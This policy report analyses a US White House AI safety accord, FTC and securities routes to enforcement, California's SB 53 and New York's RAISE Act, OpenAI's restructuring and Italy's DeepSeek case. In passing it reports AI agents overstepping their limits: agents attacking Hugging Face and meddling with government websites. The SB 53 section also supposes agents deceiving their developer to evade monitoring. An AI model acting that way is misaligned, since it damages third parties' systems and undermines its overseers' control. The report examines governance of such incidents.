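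Several people came to the White House that day but did not sign. Hindustan Times lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Nadella, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. Amazon and Microsoft both signed the EU code of practice, and Microsoft also has a testing agreement with CAISI, so a general dislike of voluntary deals doesn't explain why they didn't sign the accord.

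The accord commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits" but sets no dates. CNA, citing a White House statement, reports that officials met all six companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates. The accord's wording below comes from Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

| Layer | What the accord asks for | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure they don't hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
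| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The dates are an improvement because anyone who can get the information can now tell whether a company has done what it promised. Their order is odd, though, because companies are to hire an auditor a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could write different ones. The board committees only "aim" to meet.

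Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Each company chooses, and presumably pays, the people who will judge it. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, told the Associated Press that in-house teams and hired evaluators are both vulnerable to pressure. Nine days after the signing, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The dispute shows why an internal team's independence matters, though it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the accord.

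The accord is vaguer than the White House commitments of 2023 in some respects. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the earlier commitments had specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the accord lacks. But the companies that made the 2023 commitments did not promise a board committee or an outside audit of their controls. When the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor compliance, the White House did not answer directly.

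The accord says, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." It adds that the companies are committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### How the pledge could acquire legal force

The accord is a public pledge and sets no penalty for breaking it. But laws against deception can apply to what a company says about it, and the government could write the accord's terms into contracts or a statute.

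The FTC enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor checks its safety controls when no such auditor existed, the commission would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions. The accord's text would help the commission show this, because it says the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. A first case usually ends in an order to stop, and the company can be fined if it breaks the order.

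Section 5 works against plain lies but not much else. The commission can establish whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December, but whether the company's controls are "robust", as the accord requires, is largely a matter of opinion. A company that openly abandoned the accord would no longer be deceiving anyone. Only the commission can enforce Section 5, so if it decides not to act, an injured customer has to rely on state law instead.

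The commission's record under Trump suggests it might take a case about a false claim. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "dual approach", in which the commission has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about their products. The commission says it will act against companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". A statement about an auditor is closer to false advertising than to the kind of case the commission has dropped, though it isn't quite a statement about capabilities.

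The FTC can also cancel its orders. In 2024 the commission obtained a consent order, a settlement with legal force, against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It cancelled the order in December 2025, partly on the grounds that the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation. Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* notes that the commission rarely does this unless the company asks. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains that the cancellation followed the AI Action Plan, in which the White House told the commission to review its investigations and orders for such burdens.

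The FTC can read its powers broadly when the White House wants it to. In July 2026, acting under an executive order aimed at state AI laws, it proposed a policy stating that AI companies may be deceiving customers if they distort a model's answers for reasons they don't disclose. Moriarty calls this "a fairly aggressive theory" of the commission's authority over models in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026).

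The FTC confirmed its investigation the day after the signing, but the investigation had been under way for months, according to a New York Post report cited in Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), and is not an attempt to enforce the accord. It covers possible deception, and the agency could demand documents from the companies (ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026), so it could produce evidence about their safety claims. But the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that is following up the accord, and in that role he reports to Trump and Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He would have to decide whether to bring a case that would embarrass a project he helps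 to lead.

Securities law works in a similar way but protects investors. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are publicly traded, and Anthropic is preparing to be. If one of these companies told investors that a board committee was reviewing its safety controls when no committee had met, the SEC or the shareholders could sue. They would have to show that the statement was misleading on a point that mattered to investors, and courts often find general assurances about safety too vague to meet that test. A claim is also harder to win if the company has frankly warned investors of the risk. Anthropic's leaked share-sale prospectus said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A successful lawsuit would compensate people who lost money on the shares, not the victims of an accident.

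The SEC could require companies to disclose more. One of its advisory committees made a nonbinding recommendation in 2025 that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

Government contracts could bind the companies more directly. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless the developer had all four layers in place. A developer that broke this condition could lose the contract, and one that knowingly lied about it to get paid could face heavy penalties under the False Claims Act. The administration already attaches such conditions to some contracts. Contractors working on America.gov, the federal services website that Trump launched on the day of the accord, must follow a policy of retaining no user data. But none of the accord's reported terms mentions procurement. Such a condition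 would also reach only the companies that sell to the government, and only for as long as they choose to. An agency that relies on a model may hesitate to cancel the contract because it could suffer from losing access, as the NSA did when the administration cut off Mythos.

Of these routes, only a statute could punish a company for having bad controls and not just for describing them falsely. It would also cover companies that did not sign. Crowell & Moring say the accord does not support legislating immediately, and note that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's elements, including outside evaluation. If that bill advances, the accord would give its sponsors a useful argument, because six companies have already agreed in public that the steps are critical to safety.

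Competition law could weaken the accord. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and rivals that agree on how to run their businesses can face antitrust claims. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep any shared standard general.

### Developers ask for a law

In the models described earlier, a company signs a voluntary agreement to avoid a law or to delay one. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the accord and kept asking for a law anyway. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out in detail:

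- Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
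- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work.
- An agency would set capability thresholds that a company could not cross until its safety measures had improved to match. Amodei proposed no values for them.

Other laboratories called for government action that week, but did not all endorse the same plan. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, reports that Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Hassabis supported a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the accord, do not appear among the supporters.

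Amodei wants a law mainly because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. The logic is that of the prisoner's dilemma, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of five developers can take a precaution that costs it 3 and lowers the shared risk of disaster by an amount worth 1 to every developer. A developer also loses sales worth 4 if it alone takes the precaution, and gains sales worth 4 if it alone skips it.

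| What happens | Result for the company |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the precaution | 0 |
| It acts alone | 1 − 3 − 4 = −6 |
| Everyone takes the precaution | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Everyone else does, but it cheats | 4 + 4 = 8 |

This company would vote for a law that binds all five. It would not act alone, and it would be tempted to break a pledge that the other four were keeping. So a company can sincerely want a law and still refuse to do on its own what the law would require.

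In September, Sacks answered that Anthropic and OpenAI "are the frontier" and could slow down without anybody's permission if their unreleased models frightened them (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). He added that they already had commercial reasons to be careful, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack could expose them to lawsuits. In terms of the example, he was arguing that the loss from acting alone is much smaller than 4.

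He was partly right, because Anthropic has since delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks without a law requiring it. But his argument overlooks the legal risk of the agreement he proposed. He told the two companies that the easiest solution was for them to agree not to build superintelligence, and in the same post he accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel. Two rivals that agree to hold back a product invite the kind of lawsuits that have now begun. Each company can avoid that risk only by slowing down on its own, which puts it at a disadvantage.

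### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks's more serious accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. Other officials share his suspicion. Vice President JD Vance said the companies' request for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse" (TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

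The best argument for the charge is that an audit costs roughly the same whether the company is large or small. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Sacks says big laboratories can absorb such costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the approach "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. Townhall adds that large companies would rather have audits than liability for damage, because liability, unlike the cost of an audit, grows with the harm a product does.

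Other industries have welcomed rules that protected them. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. According to Malone News, a blog opposed to AI regulation, the large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection long before the 1906 meat inspection law and fought mainly to make taxpayers pay for it.

In the invented example, capture produces the same behaviour as sincere concern. A company that cared nothing about safety would gain 2 from the law if the rules kept out challengers worth 5 to it. Its support for a law therefore tells us little about its motives. The details of what it asks for tell us more, and on the whole they count against the accusation:

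- Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, which takes care of most of Sacks's point about small custom models. A challenger would pay for audits only once it had enough money to train a frontier model.
- The waiting period would restrict whichever company had the most capable model, and Anthropic is one of the leaders.
- A company looking for protection would want federal preemption and immunity from lawsuits. Amodei asks for neither. He wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and wrote that compliance "should not protect AI companies from liability", according to the passages that thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

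Townhall had complained that his September essay did not mention product liability, so he may have added that part in response to critics. Once there is a bill, a company's lobbyists can also ask for something different from what its chief executive wrote. Some of the charge still holds. Townhall argues that the rival with the most to lose is Meta, whose open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Letting regulators block releases would be especially hard on a company that cannot withdraw a model after people have downloaded it. Safety advocates reply that the inability to withdraw open models is a good reason for the rules to cover them. Both can be right, in which case the same rule would make people safer while also making Anthropic richer.

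The exemption for small companies creates a problem because, as Ya Libnan notes, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and customise. If a law covered these models, the objection about fixed costs would be much stronger.

Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei says a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

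### Why the White House wanted this deal

The best-supported motive is the administration's wish to avoid regulating. The June order had already ruled out compulsory licensing. On the day of the signing, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The strongest evidence is the stalled regulator. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had all supported a standards body with federal oversight, so the White House could probably have had a stronger agreement with most of the leading developers, but it chose a weaker one. In the bargaining models, the company's reluctance usually limits what a deal can achieve, but here the government seems to have been the main limit.

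Another possible explanation is that Trump wanted all six signatures, so the terms had to suit the most reluctant company. Nobody outside the talks knows whether Meta or Nvidia would have signed something stricter.

There is also good evidence that the incidents with AI agents prompted the accord. The text singles out models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways, and the companies had been disclosing such incidents for weeks. Public alarm explains why Trump wanted something to sign in September, but not why the document was so weak, since alarm alone would have favoured stricter terms.

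The text gives some support to the idea that the government wanted to shift responsibility to the companies. It states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and after the lunch Trump said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. But the government later seemed to act more like a supervisor than like someone trying to pass on the blame. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had meddled with government websites, the White House said that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional". In December it called the companies back to set deadlines, which a government that only wanted to keep its distance would hardly have done.

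The evidence that the White House meant the accord as a trial for later legislation is weak. The sentence about codification has no date and commits nobody to anything, and the December statement does not say that the companies will publish their audits or give them to the government.

Most of the companies had to change little to sign. OpenAI was already finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic was bringing in independent evaluators. Anthropic also had a particular reason not to refuse, because the administration had taken its best models off the market three months earlier. Some critics told the Associated Press that the September essays were meant to impress investors before the companies sold shares. The timing fits that explanation for Anthropic, but Altman said on the day of the accord that OpenAI would put off its share sale until it could make "confident safety decisions".

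## Negotiating binding rules: state laws and enforceable undertakings

A developer cannot opt out of a statute the way Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the White House accord, but it can influence what the statute requires. In both California and New York, the governor's veto power helped produce a weaker law.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, then a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's bills. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

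Wiener made concessions before the bill passed. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the legislature asking it to drop penalties for companies whose models had not yet harmed anyone, and Wiener partly agreed in August. Under the final text, the attorney general could seek the largest fines only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but could still ask a court to stop any violation.

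Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Same number of operations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |
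| Safety plan | Must be good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | Company publishes a description of its own approach and must follow it |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Not banned |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
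| Largest fine for a developer | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator; the state emergency office receives reports |

Both bills also protect whistleblowers and provide for a public computing cluster.

SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that used $1 billion of computing. SB 53's fines are much smaller, but the attorney general can fine a large developer for missing a report or breaking its own framework even if nobody was hurt or in danger. However, a large developer that publishes an honest description of weak precautions, and follows it, has probably complied with the law.

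### The bargaining over SB 53

SB 53 also became weaker on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, lists more than a dozen changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, they:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
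- cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers;
- let companies keep risk assessments of models they use internally out of public reports, and send the state a confidential summary instead;
- stopped cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject.

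Another, less noticed change limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A loss of control now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, as far as is known, when they attacked Hugging Face, so the attack probably fell outside that category. It might still have been reportable if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, since that category requires no injury. The attack fits much better under SB 1047, which would have covered any incident in which a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

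The official analysis is unusually good evidence of industry influence because in it the legislature's own staff state why the text changed. It doesn't show which company or association obtained each change.

In a joint letter, three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, thanked Wiener for the amendments but opposed the bill unless he amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, but got no grace period. They also objected that the bill left out small developers, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small company can build a powerful model. This objection could reflect either a large company's wish to burden smaller rivals or sincere worry about dangerous models from small companies. The committee warned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions because the last amendments were only days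 old.

Anthropic supported the bill. In its letter, which the analysis reproduces, the company said SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic would therefore have to change little to comply. It added that without the law, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety programmes. The legislature likewise found in the act that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough.

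In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. A company could then have met a state duty by signing an agreement that it was free to leave. SB 53 contains a much narrower version, which lets a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's only for reporting incidents, and only if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter.

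### Why Newsom rejected one bill and signed the other

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting, and that it lacked a basis in evidence. He did not argue that the bill was too hard on companies, and he wanted rules that could keep up with the technology and "severe consequences for bad actors".

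SB 53 does little to meet the first two objections. It has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and its revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. It takes no more account of the setting in which a model operates. SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the computing threshold every year, whereas under SB 53 officials can only recommend changes to the legislature. SB 53 is more adaptable in one respect, because companies write their own frameworks and can revise them as the technology changes.

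After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who provided the evidence he had asked for. Its leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, all endorsed SB 53 when he signed it, but the law departs from their report in places. The report cautioned against thresholds based on company size, and it emphasised independent evaluation, which the legislature had made less likely by removing the audits.

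The most plausible reason for Newsom's change of mind is that SB 53 places a lighter burden on companies, since little else in the bill addresses the objections in his veto message. Another possible reason is that his office helped write SB 53. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". A third is that federal policy had changed. In 2024 Newsom could point to the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing, but in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) cited the absence of a comprehensive federal policy as a reason for California to provide a blueprint.

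### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December, which left months to negotiate.

Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with the wording of SB 53. Legislators negotiated to restore some of their own measures, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the original bill on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in the new year, a common arrangement in New York. The stricter text was therefore law for a few months but never took effect. Legislators passed the agreed amendments, and Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes.

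| | Passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models cost more than $100 million in computing | Main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Not banned |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
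| Oversight | No new office | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |

The original bill's ban covered harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports the new fines. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

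*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes Hochul's approval message, in which she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That might explain why she wanted standard criteria for safety frameworks, but it doesn't explain a 90% cut in the fines, since a $10 million fine is as specific as a $1 million one. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The size and direction of the changes fit that account. Hochul also had her own reason to copy California, because she could present the two laws as "a unified benchmark" while the federal government did nothing.

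Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amended act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules. This was a gain for the state's legislators, and California's have no equivalent. Officials at the department could make the law more demanding without a new bill. Until the law takes effect, it is impossible to judge whether they will.

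Hochul's team also addressed a complaint from the California trade associations about models that other companies modify. Under the New York agreement, a developer reporting an incident with such a model may explain the limits of what it knows. This helps companies with little harm to the public, because a developer often can't find out how another company changed its model.

### What the compromises cost and what they bought

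Legislators in both states gave up the power to stop a dangerous release, which was the most important protection in the original bills. They also gave up most of the deterrent effect of the fines. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If breaking its own framework let such a company release a model a week early, a single fine would hardly affect the decision. The threat of bad publicity and of employees talking to the attorney general probably matters more.

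Concessions in one state also affected negotiations in the next. Once California had a law, Hochul could offer its text as a reasonable alternative to the RAISE Act, and New York's legislators had to negotiate for every addition. Wiener's compromise therefore probably weakened the law that New York ended up with. But without a milder model, Hochul might have vetoed the original bill, so the compromise may also have saved the law.

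In return, the legislators got laws. This mattered because both governors could have vetoed the bills. California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than 40 years, and a strict bill protects nobody if it is vetoed. According to the theory of legislative threats, companies concede less when a governor opposes a bill, because it is less likely to become law.

The states also got information that they had not reliably received under any pledge. California now receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally, which the public may never see. The penalty for breaking a published framework is less useful to the states, because a large developer can avoid it by changing the framework first, provided it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

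Whether a legislator should accept such a deal depends partly on how easy the law will be to strengthen later. The reports may reveal problems and build support for stricter rules, but a governor can also oppose the next bill on the grounds that the state already has an AI safety law. California's legislature will probably learn more starting in 2027, when the first yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due.

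### Federal preemption as a bargaining chip

State laws matter in Washington too, because many companies would accept a federal standard if it replaced the states' rules. Even Anthropic, while supporting SB 53, wrote that frontier safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level". The companies have a fair argument, since a developer may have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, and every new state law may add another deadline and set of definitions. A developer also trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect decide how it is built.

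In the running example from the bargaining models, suppose state laws together require a protection level of R = 3, which costs a company 4.5, and duplicate paperwork costs it another 3. The company would then accept a single federal law that costs it up to 7.5, or about R = 3.9. Stricter or more numerous state laws raise the level of protection the company would accept, so they help people who want a strong federal law, even if those people never wanted 50 different state laws.

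But the company will offer much less if it expects the state laws to disappear anyway. If it sees an even chance that courts or federal officials will remove them and put nothing in their place, its expected cost without a federal law falls to 3.75. It will then accept a federal law only up to about R = 2.7, which is weaker than the state laws it would replace. Challenging state laws in court can therefore help the companies even if most of the lawsuits fail, as long as everyone thinks they might succeed.

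President Trump attacked state AI laws in this way with an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress, which had so far refused to restrict state AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such regulation from a budget bill.

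Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act about a week after the order, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. The order may have made California's wording more attractive to her, since two similar laws are harder to attack as a patchwork, but she had proposed the rewrite before Trump signed the order.

In his signing message, Governor Newsom said California should align its rules with federal standards if those standards matched or exceeded SB 53. Congress can override the state's law without its consent, so the offer is useful mainly to California's members of Congress, who can vote against a weaker federal standard without seeming to oppose any national standard.

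The White House (2026) offered far less than that in the legislative framework it published in March. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and said that states should not regulate AI development or penalise developers for what other people do illegally with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their laws to protect children, and control over where data centres go and over their own use of AI.

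In return, the framework proposed very little on catastrophic risk. It recommended that national security agencies have the expertise to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting developers. It recommended against any new federal body to make AI rules. A law based on the framework would probably remove the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them with anything comparable. The bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan is much closer to a real exchange, because it combines preemption with compulsory safety frameworks.

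The Associated Press reported on 4 December 2026 that lawmakers in Congress still disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones, and had reached no consensus on what a final bill would contain. The most promising bipartisan plan may be a narrow one from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, which would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* in September that a meaningful federal law was unlikely before early 2029, whichever party won Congress, partly because Trump could veto it.

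That veto gives Trump the kind of power that Newsom and Hochul had, and preemption is the obvious thing for Democrats to offer him. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits for frontier developers, told the Associated Press that state laws had increased the pressure on Congress and that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. That is an advocate's forecast, but the bargaining example supports her point about pressure. A deal could still fail over how much state power to preempt. Dario Amodei's proposals, for instance, would leave states free to go further in most areas, so the White House can't assume that every frontier developer wants the same deal.

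### OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware got binding promises from OpenAI without any new law, because the company needed something from them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would have given up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, saying it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and holding discussions with both attorneys general. A company rarely credits officials for a change in its plans, so the statement is fairly strong evidence that the attorneys general influenced the result.

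OpenAI was also short of time. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, had agreed to invest up to $40 billion, but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. A lawsuit from either state could easily have lasted past that deadline. The delay alone could have been very expensive for OpenAI, so the attorneys general had leverage even without being certain of winning in court.

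The California memorandum, with its notice periods and its role for the San Francisco court, covers much of what the two states obtained. The Delaware Department of Justice's statement adds several conditions on how OpenAI must be run:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the new company, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
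- The nonprofit's safety committee can demand extra precautions, or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings.
- Within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including that chair, who are not on the company's board.

The power to halt a release is close to the one the California and New York legislatures gave up. Their bills would have let the state enforce a ban, whereas here a committee of OpenAI's own nonprofit decides. The nonprofit and the company have little separation, since under the last condition in the list almost all of the nonprofit's board members can also be directors of the company it is supposed to control. The two attorneys general can enforce the structure, but they can't order the committee to stop a particular model.

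They also let OpenAI drop its limit on how much investors could earn. The new company has ordinary shares with no such limit, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26%. Bonta's announcement also included a promise that OpenAI would stay in California, which is good for the state's economy but does nothing for safety. An official with limited leverage has to choose how to use it, and may use some of it to get things that voters will notice.

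### Italy and DeepSeek

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, had leverage over DeepSeek because it could penalize the company, rather than because DeepSeek needed its approval. In June 2025 it opened a case against DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot can produce false information. DeepSeek offered to make the warnings clearer and more immediate, and to provide them in Italian. The authority made those commitments binding and closed the case around the end of 2025, without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law. If DeepSeek breaks the commitments, the authority can fine it up to €10 million and reopen the case.

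Settling was easy for DeepSeek, because a warning takes little effort to write and the company avoided both a fine and a finding against it. The authority got its remedy quickly from a company based in China, where collecting a fine could have been difficult. But the authority gave up a ruling that might have clarified what Italian law requires of other chatbot companies.

DeepSeek had been less cooperative with Italy's privacy regulator in January 2025. It told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek may have learned from this that ignoring Italian officials could hurt its business, although the company has not said so.

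In both cases the officials' legal powers limited what they could ask for. OpenAI's charitable purpose includes developing AI safely, so the attorneys general had grounds to ask who could halt a release. The Italian case was about misleading consumers, so the authority had no basis for demanding that DeepSeek test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

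## Broken company pledges and how governments responded

If DeepSeek breaks its promises to Italy's competition authority, the authority can fine it. Most promises that frontier developers have made to governments carry no such penalty. When a company breaks one, officials must decide whether to negotiate tighter terms, pass a law, or accept another similar pledge. A government that learns from failed deals should choose tighter terms or a law more often as the failures add up. Governments have moved somewhat in that direction since 2023, but most of those that passed laws had not collected the pledges.

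### Scoring the White House commitments

The 2023 commitments to the White House had eight parts, which the companies intended to follow until laws on the same issues took effect. To check compliance, Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' wording, and looked for answers in the public documents of all 16 signatories.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
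|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and harm to children | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models for dangers, using outside experts as well as staff | 35% |
| Use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |
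| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights (the files that anyone would need to run the model) from theft | 23% |

A company got a point for each question if its own documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues blame many of the disagreements on the commitments, which don't define, for instance, how much testing is enough.

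The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September.

The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. They differ only because Palantir is scored zero in the first and given full marks in the second. Security is the weakest area by either figure. The 92% average for marking AI-generated content overstates how well companies did, because those that make no audio or images got most of the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

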